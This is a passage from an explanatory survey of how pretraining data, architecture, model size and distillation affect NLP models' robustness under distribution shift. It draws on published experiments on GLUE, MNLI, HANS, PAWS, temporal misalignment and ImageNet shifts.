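The self-pretrained and standard models have similar accuracy, but exactly one of them was correct on 14.8% of the MNLI test set. For two fine-tuning runs of the same pretrained model, the figure was about 7%. This suggests that the two kinds of model have learned different things, so they may well differ on shifted text too.

Krishna and colleagues fine-tuned each self-pretrained model on GLUE, where the standard ELECTRA averaged 79.4 and a model with no pretraining 53.2. The model pretrained on 1.4 GB of Amazon reviews reached only 66.1, while the one pretrained on 27 MB of news reached 74.3 and the one pretrained on MNLI's mixed genres 78.3. Neither quantity nor variety seems to fully explain these scores, because shuffling the order of the sentences in the MNLI text lowered its score to 62.8 without changing its words or genres. In this case, the arrangement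 of the text mattered more than its source.

Small differences between these models may be due to chance. In another experiment, the researchers split the Quora questions at random into two halves and pretrained one model on each. The second model scored about 4 points higher than the first, whichever half the models were fine-tuned on. Random halves of one dataset should be about equally varied, so this gap probably comes from chance in the pretraining run.

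### Changing the mix of the corpus

Longpre and colleagues pretrained 28 language models of 1.5 billion parameters each, changing one feature of the text at a time. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so those with smaller collections repeated more text. This removes differences in training length, one of the problems in comparing BERT with RoBERTa.

To test the mix of sources, the Pile, an 800 GB collection, was divided into nine kinds of text, and models were pretrained with one kind removed at a time. Each model was fine-tuned on a single dataset, Natural Questions, and its F1 was measured on 27 question-answering datasets, nearly all from other sources. The changes below are relative to the model pretrained on the full collection.

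| Source removed | Share of the text | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (general web pages) | 27% | −4.8 |
| Books | 7% | −2.7 |
| OpenWeb (pages linked from Reddit) | 7% | −1.4 |
| PubMed | 15% | −1.2 |
| Legal | 9% | −0.6 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3 |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.1 |
| Academic papers | 13% | +0.2 |
| Social | 1% | +0.4 |

Removing books, which make up 7% of the text, lowered scores by 2.7, whereas removing code and mathematics, nearly three times as much text, had almost no effect. This is the best evidence here that content matters apart from quantity. General web text helped even on academic questions, where scores fell by 5.9 without Common Crawl but rose by 2.2 without the academic papers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that broad sources already contain a lot of academic material.

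Pretraining on text that closely matched the test text sometimes helped. Removing PubMed from the pretraining data lowered scores on biomedical questions by 5.8, more than removing any other source did.

The results are noisy, though. For no obvious reason, removing Wikipedia raised scores by 7.2 on the contrast sets, which are questions that people edited by hand to make them harder. The researchers had the resources for only one pretraining run per collection.

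The scores show that pretraining on web text and books raises accuracy on unfamiliar questions, but not whether it reduces the drop in accuracy under distribution shift. The comparison does not include each model's score on Natural Questions alongside its scores on other datasets, so the models without web text may be worse at answering questions in general, as the trend-line view would predict.

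Filtering experiments give further evidence against data quantity as the source of the gain. Longpre and colleagues scored web pages with a simple classifier that favours text resembling Wikipedia and books. Removing the 9% of pages with the lowest scores raised average question-answering performance by 2.5, and removing more than half of the collection still left performance 0.7 above that of the unfiltered model. Removing the 27% with the *highest* scores lowered performance by 3.1.

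But a filter that makes a collection cleaner can also make it narrower. The researchers removed web pages that an automatic detector rated as toxic. At the strictest setting, which removed 39% of the text, average question-answering performance fell by 2.7. On one set of hateful comments, the model's AUROC for recognising them fell from 84.2 to 75.6, even after fine-tuning on labelled comments. Removing the *least* toxic pages raised the AUROC slightly, so pretraining on some abusive text apparently helps a model recognise abuse.

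### When the test text is newer

A model's pretraining data stops at some date, so it lacks anything written later. Labelled examples can also become a poor guide to the task as they age. To measure this second effect, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on eight tasks. They kept the test set fixed and varied the period the labelled training data came from, using the same amount of data each time. Harder test text therefore can't explain a loss, which makes their measure close to the target drop.

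Write *S*(*a*, *b*) for the score of a model trained on period *a* and tested on period *b*. The loss from using training data of the wrong period is

$$D = S(b, b) - S(a, b)$$

The researchers plot *D* when the training data is newer than the test data and −*D* when it is older, so the losses form one rising line. The slope of that line, averaged over test periods, estimates the points lost per period of mismatch.

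F1 fell at very different rates across tasks. It dropped 7.7 points per period for guessing a US politician's party from a tweet, 5.5 for identifying the publisher of a news article, about 1 for recognising whether a name in a tweet is a person, place or organisation, and only 0.3 for predicting star ratings on Yelp. The two Twitter tasks use the same kind of text, so changes in language can't fully explain the difference. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, but the ratio had reversed by 2020, and a classifier would not learn of that change from more pretraining text.

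*Set the Clock* (2024) likewise cites Agarwal and Nenkova (2022) as evidence that the effect of time depends on the task. In the fake-news audit described earlier, the transformer kept nearly all of its accuracy on articles from a different period.

Developers can update an ageing classifier in two ways. They can continue pretraining on recent unlabelled text, which is cheap, or pay people to label recent examples. Luu and colleagues tried both. GPT-2 fine-tuned on 2015 tweets to predict party affiliation scored 48.4 F1 on 2020 tweets, about what guessing would give. Further pretraining on 2020 tweets raised this to 50.8, while fine-tuning on labelled 2020 tweets instead raised it to 78.0.

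Unlabelled text helped more on scientific abstracts, but its date hardly mattered. A model fine-tuned on labelled abstracts from 1980–1999 scored 57.2 on those from 2010–2016. Extra pretraining on scientific text raised this to 66.8 when the text was from 2010–2016 and to 66.4 when it was from 1980–1999. Fine-tuning on newer labelled abstracts without the extra pretraining gave 72.5.

Longpre and colleagues varied the age of the original pretraining text as well as the age of the labels. They pretrained models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. Accuracy on political tweets from 2021 shows the effect of each update:

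| Pretraining text up to | Labelled tweets from 2009–2013 | Labelled tweets from 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 67.2 | 91.9 |
| 2022 | 69.0 | 93.8 |

Newer labels add about 25 points and newer pretraining text about 2. Across the five tasks tested, each year of mismatch with the test data lowered scores by an average of 2.8 points for labels and 0.4 for pretraining text. Recent labels did not remove the effect of mismatched pretraining text, which was larger when the test text was newer than the pretraining text than when it was older. At 0.4 points a year, pretraining text five years older than the test text would lower scores by about 2 points, nearly as much as the difference between BERT Large's and RoBERTa's drops on the film reviews. Differences between models from different years on a recent test set may therefore partly reflect the age of their pretraining text.

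Neither study included a from-scratch model, so we don't know whether an LSTM's performance would decline faster over time. Recent language models are pretrained on far more text, but they still depend on the examples used to adapt them. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) fine-tuned the same pretrained models (two sizes of Qwen2.5 and a Llama 3 model) on different sets of real user prompts and answers. They then compared each fine-tuned model with another copy fine-tuned on prompts from the same period, user group or place as the test prompts.

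With GPT-4o as the judge, the mismatched models lost an average of 73% of the comparisons, and 88% when the mismatch was between user groups. These loss rates aren't drops in accuracy, because a model can lose most comparisons by a small margin. They show how consistently matching examples helped, but they show little about how much worse the other answers were.

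## How much of the gain comes from size and architecture

RoBERTa differs from an LSTM in architecture as well as pretraining data. In the 2020 comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues, all of the transformers and none of the LSTMs or ConvNets have pretrained encoders, so the transformers' lead could come from pretraining, architecture, or both. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), which introduced a difficult inference test called HANS, left open whether BERT beat the other models because it had seen far more text or because of its architecture.

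Separating the effects of architecture and pretraining requires comparing transformers and non-transformers, each with and without a pretrained encoder. If architecture explains the gain, a transformer should beat an LSTM even when both start from random weights. If pretraining explains it, an LSTM with a pretrained encoder should do nearly as well as BERT. The table lists the main tasks on which researchers have tested each combination under natural shift, with non-transformers split into LSTMs and ConvNets.

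| Encoder | Random starting weights | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | | Sentiment, similarity, inference, paraphrase, reading comprehension |
| LSTM | Sentiment, similarity, inference, paraphrase, reading comprehension | Sentiment, inference, reading comprehension |
| ConvNet | Sentiment, similarity | |

For the two empty cells there are scores on standard tests and on artificial test sets, which support some indirect conclusions.

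### Transformers without pretraining

A transformer that starts from random weights does badly even on text like its training data. *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume et al., 2019) trained a transformer similar to BERT from scratch on MNLI and SQuAD for 500,000 steps. It reached 66.3% on MNLI and an F1 of only 14.9 on SQuAD, where the pretrained BERT Base reached 86.5. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani et al., 2020), BERT Base averaged 67.9% on MNLI over five runs when starting from random weights and 84.5% when starting from pretrained ones.

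Krishna and colleagues trained a small ELECTRA model without pretraining, and it scored 65.5% on MNLI with about an eighth as many parameters as BERT Base. So without pretraining, a much larger transformer scores at most two or three points higher on this task.

All three score lower than older designs. The LSTM-based ESIM scores 78.1% on MNLI, and the simplest LSTM that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained there scored 73.1%. The comparison slightly favors LSTMs, which usually start from pretrained word vectors, but it gives no evidence that the transformer design has an advantage of its own. The transformers probably do worse because an LSTM is built to read words in order, while a transformer has to learn from its training examples which words to relate to one another, and a few hundred thousand labelled pairs may be too few.

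Tu and colleagues also tested their models on two challenge sets. HANS consists of template-generated inference pairs in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but often does not follow from it. The transformer with random weights scored 49.9%, ESIM 49.1% and the pretrained BERT Base 62.5%, against 50% for guessing. On PAWS, a set of paraphrase pairs with the same words in a different order, the three scored 40.6%, 38.9% and 36.1%. The transformer design alone therefore gained at most two points over ESIM on either set, and pretraining helped only on HANS. Researchers built both sets to defeat a known shortcut, so these scores don't show how much a from-scratch transformer would lose under a natural shift, such as from critics' sentences to viewers' reviews.

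### Pretrained models that are not transformers

In *Are Pre-trained Convolutions Better than Pre-trained Transformers?*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) compared transformers and ConvNets on familiar text. They built a transformer and three kinds of ConvNet, each with about 230 million parameters. The ConvNets replace the transformer's self-attention with filters that cover a window of nearby words. They pretrained all four models to fill in missing stretches of words, using the same web text and the same number of steps. They then trained each model on several tasks, with and without pretraining. The table gives accuracy for the two film-review datasets.

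| Model | SST-2, from scratch | SST-2, pretrained | IMDb, from scratch | IMDb, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 78.4 | 92.1 | 84.8 | 94.2 |
| Lightweight ConvNet | 81.7 | 92.2 | 85.9 | 93.6 |
| Dilated ConvNet | 79.0 | 92.1 | 85.8 | 93.9 |
| Dynamic ConvNet | 82.8 | 91.6 | 85.7 | 93.4 |

Pretraining adds between 8 and 14 points. Architecture makes a difference of up to 4 points without pretraining, in favour of the ConvNets, and less than a point with it. The reported scores are each model's best on the validation set, so the absolute numbers are probably a little high, but that should affect all the models alike.

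Architecture matters much more when the input has two parts. Pretrained ConvNets reached about 75% accuracy on MNLI, compared with about 84% for transformers, and an F1 of about 70 on SQuAD, compared with about 90. Tay and colleagues attributed this to the ConvNets having no way to compare words in one text with words in the other. Adding a single cross-attention layer, which does this, raised the ConvNets' MNLI accuracy to about 83%.

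Part of the transformers' lead on sentence similarity in 2020 therefore probably came from comparing the two sentences word by word, which the from-scratch models tested could not do. This ability depends on architecture, but an LSTM model can have it too, as ESIM does.

COGS is the only test of the pretrained ConvNets under distribution shift. It is an artificial dataset in which a model turns English sentences into logical formulas, including sentences that combine words and structures in ways it never saw in training. The transformer scored 77.5% on these unfamiliar combinations and the ConvNet 76.9%, while both scored 95% on familiar ones.

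Mamba, a newer alternative to the transformer, reads text from left to right and carries a running state, as an LSTM does. *State Space Models are Strong Text Rerankers* (2024) trained Mamba models and transformers to put search results in order of relevance, then tested them on 13 datasets from other domains. Mamba-2, with 1.3 billion parameters, averaged 53.6 on a ranking measure that rewards placing relevant texts near the top, and OPT, a transformer of the same size, averaged 52.7. The test covered ranking rather than classification, and the two models' pretraining also differed, but the result gives no reason to attribute robustness to the transformer design.

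The most direct evidence comes from pretrained LSTMs. Howard and Ruder tested theirs on text similar to its training data, but ELMo has been tested on shifted text. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton trained sentiment classifiers on 3,400 IMDb reviews and tested them on Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews.

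| Model | IMDb | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with random starting weights | 80.4 | 65.9 | 55.3 | 78.0 |
| Linear classifier on word counts | 85.1 | 74.7 | 61.2 | 81.8 |
| LSTM with ELMo | 82.4 | 79.1 | 69.5 | 82.0 |
| BERT Base | 90.2 | 80.0 | 79.3 | 85.3 |

On IMDb, the two LSTMs are only 2 points apart, which is within sampling error if the test set is the 488 reviews that the researchers held out. On the unfamiliar sets, the LSTM with ELMo is ahead by 13.2 points on Amazon, 14.2 on Twitter and 4.0 on Yelp. The lead of BERT Base over the from-scratch LSTM can be split into two steps:

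$$\text{BERT} - \text{LSTM} = (\text{BERT} - \text{ELMo}) + (\text{ELMo} - \text{LSTM})$$

Averaged over the three shifted sets, BERT's lead is 15.1 points. ELMo, which has no transformer, accounts for 10.5 of those points, or about 70%, and the step from ELMo to BERT adds the other 4.7, allowing for rounding. On IMDb itself, ELMo accounts for only 2.0 points of BERT's 9.8-point lead and the step to BERT adds 7.8, so most of ELMo's contribution doesn't show up on the standard test.

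The word-count model's results are further evidence that shifted scores do not simply follow standard scores. The model beats the LSTM with ELMo by 2.7 points on IMDb but loses to it by 4.4 on Amazon and 8.3 on Twitter.

ELMo's 10.5-point gain over the from-scratch LSTM includes whatever GloVe or word2vec would have provided, because the LSTM started with random word vectors. The training set was also very small, and pretraining helps most when training data is scarce. In the reading-comprehension results from Miller and colleagues, where models had almost 90,000 training questions, the trend line accounted for over 80% of ELMo's gain on unfamiliar text.

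*Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition* (2020) separates the contribution of word vectors from that of context. The task is to find names in text, so models label individual words rather than whole texts. ELMo's lowest layer gives each word one fixed vector, and the layers above it adjust that vector to the surrounding sentence. Adding those pretrained layers helped most on text from other domains, especially the genres furthest from the news articles used for training. A further LSTM trained only on the labelled names helped more on text similar to the training data. In the hardest transfer, from news to the WNUT collection, adding it to ELMo or BERT made results worse. This fits the idea that a network learns patterns specific to its labelled examples, while a pretrained encoder adds knowledge of language from other text.

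The remaining gap is between ELMo and BERT, which are both pretrained. Yogatama and colleagues trained each on SQuAD and tested it on four other question sets. The two models are almost the same size, with about 100 million parameters in ELMo and 110 million in BERT Base.

| Model | SQuAD | TriviaQA | QuAC | QA-SRL | QA-ZRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo with LSTM layers | 81.8 | 32.9 | 45.0 | 68.7 | 60.2 |
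| BERT Base | 86.5 | 35.6 | 56.2 | 77.5 | 55.3 |

BERT scores 4.7 points higher than the LSTM on SQuAD and an average of 4.5 points higher on the other four sets. Replacing the LSTM with a transformer therefore helped about as much on unfamiliar data as on familiar data. Results varied widely across the four unfamiliar sets. BERT was 11 points ahead on QuAC (questions asked in a dialogue) but 5 points behind on QA-ZRE (questions about relations between things).

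The evidence that the transformer architecture helps is stronger for natural language inference, where ESIM with ELMo lost 24.4 points from SNLI to MNLI and BERT lost 14.9. But BERT and ELMo also differ in their pretraining text, in the words they learn to predict, and in how developers adapt them to the task, so this gap can't be attributed to architecture alone. Awadalla and colleagues found no difference in robustness between the three main transformer designs.

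### Larger models

Hendrycks and colleagues compared BERT Base, which has 110 million parameters, with BERT Large, which has 340 million, and concluded that larger models are not necessarily more robust. Because of rounding, the published drops below can differ by 0.1 from those found by subtraction.

| Trained on, then tested on | BERT Base | Drop | BERT Large | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, then IMDb | 91.9 to 87.5 | 4.4 | 93.6 to 88.3 | 5.3 |
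| CNN, then Daily Mail | 53.2 to 46.7 | 6.6 | 67.2 to 59.8 | 7.4 |
| MSRvid, then Images | 92.4 to 85.8 | 6.6 | 93.9 to 86.8 | 7.1 |
| MSRpar, then Headlines | 78.8 to 73.0 | 5.8 | 81.6 to 71.7 | 9.9 |
| Headlines, then MSRpar | 87.0 to 69.9 | 17.1 | 88.3 to 63.6 | 24.7 |

BERT Large has the larger drop in every row. The paper also plots several sizes of ALBERT, without giving the scores, and again the larger versions did not have smaller drops, although larger models do have smaller drops in image recognition.

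BERT Large scores higher on the unfamiliar text in the first three rows, so a developer would still choose it there. Its lead on the newspaper questions barely changes, from 14.0 points on CNN to 13.1 on the Daily Mail. Its advantage shrinks more on film reviews, where it makes 21% fewer errors than BERT Base on SST-2 but only 6% fewer on IMDb.

The two news rows are the only ones where the larger model ends up behind. Variation between training runs could account for that.

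Results can vary widely between fine-tuning runs. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) fine-tuned BERT Base on MNLI 16 times and found a standard deviation of 0.2 points on MNLI and 4 points on HANS, a challenge set. Natural shifts may produce less variation, but a 6-point gap between single runs on small datasets is weak evidence that larger models do worse.

The same study covers a wider range of sizes.

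| Model | Parameters, millions | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 | 67.4 | 50.0 |
| BERT-mini | 11.3 | 76.3 | 52.3 |
| BERT-small | 29.1 | 78.4 | 51.1 |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 | 80.0 | 52.0 |
| BERT Base | 110 | 84.0 | 69.0 |
| BERT Large | 340 | 86.5 | 77.8 |
| RoBERTa Base | 125 | 87.5 | 77.7 |

MNLI accuracy rises steadily with model size, while HANS accuracy stays near chance until BERT Base and then jumps. From BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, accuracy rises by nearly 13 points on MNLI but barely improves on HANS. RoBERTa Base matches BERT Large on HANS with about a third of the parameters, so better pretraining can substitute for size.

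Newer work is more favourable to large models, but it seldom isolates the effect of size. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) criticises an earlier ranking of fine-tuned models on shifted sets for not controlling for the models' standard scores or for the size and quality of the pretrained models. *DACTYL* (2025), a study of detectors of AI-written text, found that larger fine-tuned classifiers had higher average scores on a shifted test set. This doesn't show that their scores dropped less under shift, because the larger detectors could simply be better at the task.

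*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) fine-tuned language models of different sizes to predict what people do in psychology experiments, then tested them on familiar experiments and on 18 held-out ones. The table shows how much better a model predicts on each set when it is ten times larger. The differences are in nats. An advantage of 0.1 nats means the larger model gave about 10% more probability to what people actually did.

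| Model family | Familiar, before fine-tuning | Familiar, after | Unfamiliar, before | Unfamiliar, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.062 | 0.014 | 0.118 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3 | 0.177 | 0.026 | 0.204 | 0.172 |

After fine-tuning, larger models do little better than smaller ones on familiar experiments but keep most of their advantage on unfamiliar ones. The film reviews showed the opposite pattern, with BERT Large's lead shrinking on the new text. The fine-tuned models may be close to a ceiling on the familiar experiments, leaving larger ones little room to do better. Predicting behaviour is a different task from labelling text, so the result is more a reason to repeat the test on classifiers than evidence about them.

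### Compressed models

Developers who want a smaller model that is cheaper to run often use distillation, in which they train a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. DistilBERT is a student of BERT. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that distillation can reduce robustness, and warned that testing compressed models only on text similar to their training data may hide this loss.

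Their main example is reading comprehension. When trained on CNN questions, DistilBERT scored 45.0 on CNN and 34.8 on Daily Mail, a drop of 10.2 points compared with 6.6 for BERT Base. But the Daily Mail questions are harder for every model except RoBERTa, and DistilBERT scores only 36.7 on them even when trained on them. Its target drop is therefore 1.9 points, and 1.1 in the other direction, compared with 1.5 and 1.4 for BERT Base. By this measure, distillation did not hurt robustness. DistilBERT is much worse at the task, and its score depends more on the test set.

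Inference is a better example of size helping. When trained on telephone calls, DistilBERT lost 1.9 points on letters and 1.4 on face-to-face conversations, while BERT Base gained 0.9 on letters and lost 0.7 face-to-face. DistilBERT's gap to BERT Base grew from 3.9 points on telephone calls to 6.7 on letters. On Yelp, however, DistilBERT averaged 91.6% on unfamiliar cuisines, ahead of BERT Base (90.5%) and BERT Large (90.9%). With one task favoring larger models, one favoring the smaller model and one neutral, the evidence that size helps is weak.

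There is still good reason to expect hidden losses. A student learns by reducing its average disagreement with the teacher over some collection of text, so a pattern rare in that collection has little influence on what it learns. Suppose 1% of familiar texts contain a difficult construction, which the teacher gets right 90% of the time and the student 50%. This lowers the student's score on the standard test by 0.4 points relative to the teacher's, too little to notice. If the construction appears in 20% of the texts from a new source, the gap grows to 8 points.

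Even without compression, models with similar standard scores can perform differently on other tests. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) found that copies of BERT with similar MNLI scores varied widely on HANS. In *Generalization in NLI*, BERT Base scored about 84% on MNLI with either of two training programs, but 54% on HANS with one and 69% with the other. If changing the training program can have this effect, compression could too.

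DistilBERT's results cannot show that distillation itself hurts performance, because DistilBERT is also smaller than its teacher. The smaller BERT models in the HANS table also stayed near chance. A fair test would compare DistilBERT with an ordinarily pretrained model of the same size, on both in-distribution and shifted text.

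## Which failures pretraining repairs and which it leaves

How much pretraining helps under a given shift may depend more on why the model fails than on the pretraining text or the network's size and design, which don't fully explain why the benefit varies so much between shifts. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) propose as a rule of thumb that pretraining helps when a model meets inputs unlike anything in its training data, but not when the training data contain a misleading pattern.

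Cohen-Wang and colleagues illustrate the rule with a classifier that tells cats from dogs. If all the training photos show daylight, night-time photos contain lighting absent from training, and the model has to extrapolate. They call this an out-of-support shift. Suppose instead that 90% of the training cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. The model can do well by relying on the background, but it will fail if the pattern reverses, even though both animals appeared in both settings during training. They call this an in-support shift, because any input from it could reasonably have come from the training source.

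### The argument from logistic regression

The theory behind the rule concerns logistic regression, the kind of classifier that usually sits on top of word counts. Each text is a list of numbers *x*, its label *y* is 1 or −1, and the model learns a list of weights *w* by minimising

$$L(w) = \sum_{(x,y)} \log\left(1 + e^{-y\,(w \cdot x)}\right)$$

over the training examples. Cohen-Wang and colleagues make two assumptions. The training inputs must leave at least one direction unused, so that they lie in a subspace *W* with fewer dimensions than the full input space. The loss must also have a minimum, which rules out data that a linear model can classify perfectly, since larger weights would then always reduce the loss.

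The model starts from some weights, random or pretrained, and gradient descent repeatedly moves them against the gradient, which is

$$\nabla L(w) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \frac{y}{1 + e^{y\,(w \cdot x)}}\; x$$

This is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so every step lies inside *W*. The part of the starting weights at right angles to *W* therefore never changes. Inside *W*, the loss is strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has only one lowest point. With a suitable step size, gradient descent reaches that point from any start. The final weights are

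$$\hat{w} = w^{*} + \text{proj}_{W^{\perp}}\, w_{\text{init}}$$

where *w*\* depends only on the training data and the second term is the part of the starting weights at right angles to *W*. Pretraining can change only this second term, which has no effect on inputs inside *W*.

A classifier with two features shows both cases. The first feature is 1 if a review contains "great" and −1 if it contains "awful". The second is 1 for "gripping", −1 for "plodding" and 0 for neither. The training reviews are about kitchen products, so the second feature is always 0 and training leaves its weight at the initial value. If "great" and "awful" point to the correct label in three quarters of the training reviews, the first weight that best fits them is ln 3, or about 1.10. If the second weight is −0.2 in a from-scratch model and 2 in a pretrained one, the two models make the same predictions on kitchen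 reviews. But for a film review that contains "gripping" and neither "great" nor "awful", the from-scratch model gives a 45% probability of a positive label and the pretrained model gives 88%.

In another version of the example, the second feature is the page layout, 1 for website A and −1 for website B. The training set has 20 positive reviews. In 12 of them both features point to the correct label, in 4 only the layout does, in 3 only the word does, and in 1 neither does. The 20 negative reviews mirror these. The best weights are ln 3 (1.10) for the word and ln 4 (1.39) for the layout. The training inputs now span both directions, so a pretrained model that starts with a weight of 3 on the word and 0 on the layout ends with the same weights as a from-scratch model. When the features disagree, both models follow the layout. They score 80% on text like the training data and 20% if the link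 between website and label reverses. A model that used only the word would score 75% on both.

The example simplifies what pretraining does. A pretrained encoder has no weight linking "gripping" to positive reviews, because the developer adds a new output layer for each task. It probably helps by giving "gripping" and "great" similar representations, so that what the output layer learns about one also applies to the other. The theorem doesn't cover this, since it treats the inputs as fixed, whereas fine-tuning changes the representations too. It also assumes that training runs until the loss stops falling. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that pretrained models fine-tuned only briefly or with very small steps kept some advantage on a misleading pattern but were less accurate overall.

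### The evidence from images

All of their experiments used images. They compared 78 from-scratch models with 55 pretrained ones on ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled by the object they show, and fitted the trend line only to the from-scratch models. Awadalla and colleagues could not make this comparison for question answering because they had no from-scratch models.

On ImageNet-V2, a newer test set that closely resembles the original, no pretrained model was more than 1.80 points above the line. The largest model had 1 billion parameters and was trained on 2 billion captioned images. On ImageNet Sketch, which consists of drawings of the same objects, some pretrained models were far above the line.

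Cohen-Wang and colleagues then built four shifts by altering ImageNet itself.

| Change between training and test | What the model faces | Pretrained models relative to the line |
|---|---|---|
| Half the training images have a tint that matches their class; test tints are random | Misleading pattern | About level |
| Half the classes supply a fifth of the training images and four fifths of the test images | Misleading pattern | About level |
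| Only the test images have a random tint | New kind of input | Well above |
| Only the test images are upside down | New kind of input | Well above |

Natural shifts usually mix the two kinds. To separate them, the researchers trained a classifier to tell ImageNet photographs from the images in each shifted set, then used it to estimate which shifted images could have come from ImageNet. Pretraining helped much more on the drawings and artworks that looked unlike ImageNet photographs than on those that looked like them. The difference remained after the researchers reweighted the images so that both groups were equally hard for from-scratch models.

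The group of familiar-looking drawings contains only 162 of more than 50,000 images, though, so the sampling error on an accuracy near 50% is about 4 points. ImageNet-V2 is also a partial exception. The classifier marked 8,080 of its 10,000 images as unlike the training data, but pretraining hardly helped on them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that these images look much like the originals and that scores fall because more of them are hard. If so, a shift can be out-of-support by their measure even when extrapolation is not the main problem.

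The last experiment tests a way to repair both kinds of failure at once. The task is to tell blond from non-blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where 24% of the women but 2% of the men are blond. A pretrained model fine-tuned on the full collection did little better on its worst group than the trend line predicted. The same pretrained model was then fine-tuned on just 64 images, 32 photographs of women and a copy of each with the hair colour edited to the opposite class. This model was accurate and did much better on its worst group, although it had seen no men during fine-tuning. From-scratch models needed many more edited images to approach its accuracy. The balanced images removed the misleading pattern, and pretraining helped the model apply what it learned from women to men.

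Pretraining can also introduce misleading patterns. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite Salman and colleagues (2022), who found that a model pretrained on ImageNet, which has a tennis ball class, stayed sensitive to tennis balls after fine-tuning on a task without them.

### Learning from rare counterexamples

Text is a harder test of the claim that pretraining leaves misleading patterns in place. One such pattern is word overlap between premise and hypothesis, which usually signals entailment in MNLI but not in HANS pairs such as the premise "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" and the hypothesis "The manager saw the tourists". Tu and colleagues found that pretrained models outperform from-scratch ones on HANS, and that the lead grows from BERT Base (62.5% accuracy) to BERT Large (71.4%) and RoBERTa Large (77.1%).

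They attribute this to a small number of training examples that contradict the shortcut. In 727 of MNLI's 393,000 training pairs (about 0.2%), the hypothesis uses only words from the premise but does not follow from it. A from-scratch model seems to learn little from so few examples, and a pretrained model learns more.

To test the explanation, Tu and colleagues sorted the non-entailment pairs by word overlap and removed increasing numbers of them from the training data, starting with the highest overlap. As a control, they removed the same numbers at random, which did not change HANS accuracy. Removing the high-overlap pairs lowered accuracy for every model. With 6.4% removed, most pretrained models were close to chance and no better than from-scratch ones, though RoBERTa Large did slightly better. If the percentage refers to the whole training set, 6.4% is about 25,000 pairs, so the models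 had probably also been learning from pairs with high but incomplete overlap.

The scores on different kinds of HANS pair fit this explanation too.

| How the hypothesis reuses the premise | BERT Base | RoBERTa Base |
|---|---|---|
| Same words in any order | 75.8 | 88.5 |
| A complete clause or phrase of the premise | 59.1 | 70.0 |
| An unbroken run of words from the premise | 52.7 | 63.9 |

Of the 727 counterexamples in MNLI, 85% are of the first kind, on which both models do best. BERT Base scores barely above chance on unbroken runs of words, for which it had very few counterexamples in training.

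On paraphrase, the same mechanism gave pretrained models little help. Of the 364,000 pairs in the Quora training set, 247 have identical words but different meanings, and pretrained models still did badly on PAWS, which consists of pairs like these. PAWS sentences are longer and more complex than those in HANS. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on nearly 12,000 examples from each set, every model quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS but struggled to reach about 90% on PAWS. The number of counterexamples a model needs therefore depends on how hard the pattern is.

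Training BERT Base on several inference and paraphrase datasets at once raised its accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%. Most of that gain depended on 228 counterexamples in the Quora data. Removing them lowered accuracy to 38.2%, compared with 44.3% when 228 random pairs were removed. Accuracy on the ordinary Quora test stayed at 91.3% throughout, so a developer using only that test would have seen no difference.

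Training length also matters. BERT Base stopped improving on MNLI after about three passes through the training data but kept improving on HANS until about the tenth. An earlier HANS result from shorter training was 53.8%, almost 9 points lower. HANS scores vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points here, but the gap is probably too large to be chance alone.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

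Two papers make claims about pretraining that seem to contradict each other because they use "extrapolation" to mean different things. Cohen-Wang and colleagues claim that pretraining helps specifically with extrapolation, by which they mean coping with inputs unlike the training data, such as night-time photos. Tu and colleagues claim that pretraining does not allow models to extrapolate to unseen patterns, by which they mean overcoming a shortcut when nothing in the training data contradicts it.

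Cohen-Wang and colleagues regard their findings as compatible with those of Tu and colleagues. In one version of their tint experiment, 90% of the training images had a tint that matched their class, and pretrained models did rise above the trend line. The researchers suggest that images with other tints were so rare that handling them was close to extrapolation, and that Tu and colleagues saw the same effect with rare sentence pairs.

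This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. In the website example, if we remove every training review in which the word and the layout disagree, the remaining inputs lie on a single line, so training fixes only the sum of the two weights, at ln 12 or about 2.48. A model that starts from zero splits this sum equally, so it has no preference when the features disagree. The pretrained model that started with 3 on the word and 0 on the layout ends with about 2.74 and −0.26, so it follows the word. In the linear model, pretraining can therefore help when the counterexamples are missing, but it makes no difference once there are enough of them to fix both weights. Tu and colleagues found the reverse on HANS, where pretrained models led when the counterexamples were present and lost most of their lead without them.

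One likely reason is that pretraining on plain text doesn't teach a model which features determine the labels. BERT may learn a lot about who did what in a sentence during pretraining, but it still needs labelled counterexamples to learn that this, not word overlap, determines entailment. Pretraining seems to reduce how many it needs, because the grammatical information is already in the representation.

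The two sets of experiments therefore agree that pretrained and from-scratch models both fail when the training data almost never contradict a misleading pattern. With a few hundred clear counterexamples, a pretrained model can partly overcome such a pattern, at least on HANS, so the image experiments don't show that pretraining never helps with misleading patterns in text. However, HANS is built from templates, so these results don't show how often natural text contains counterexamples simple enough to learn from.

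### When the source of a document predicts its label

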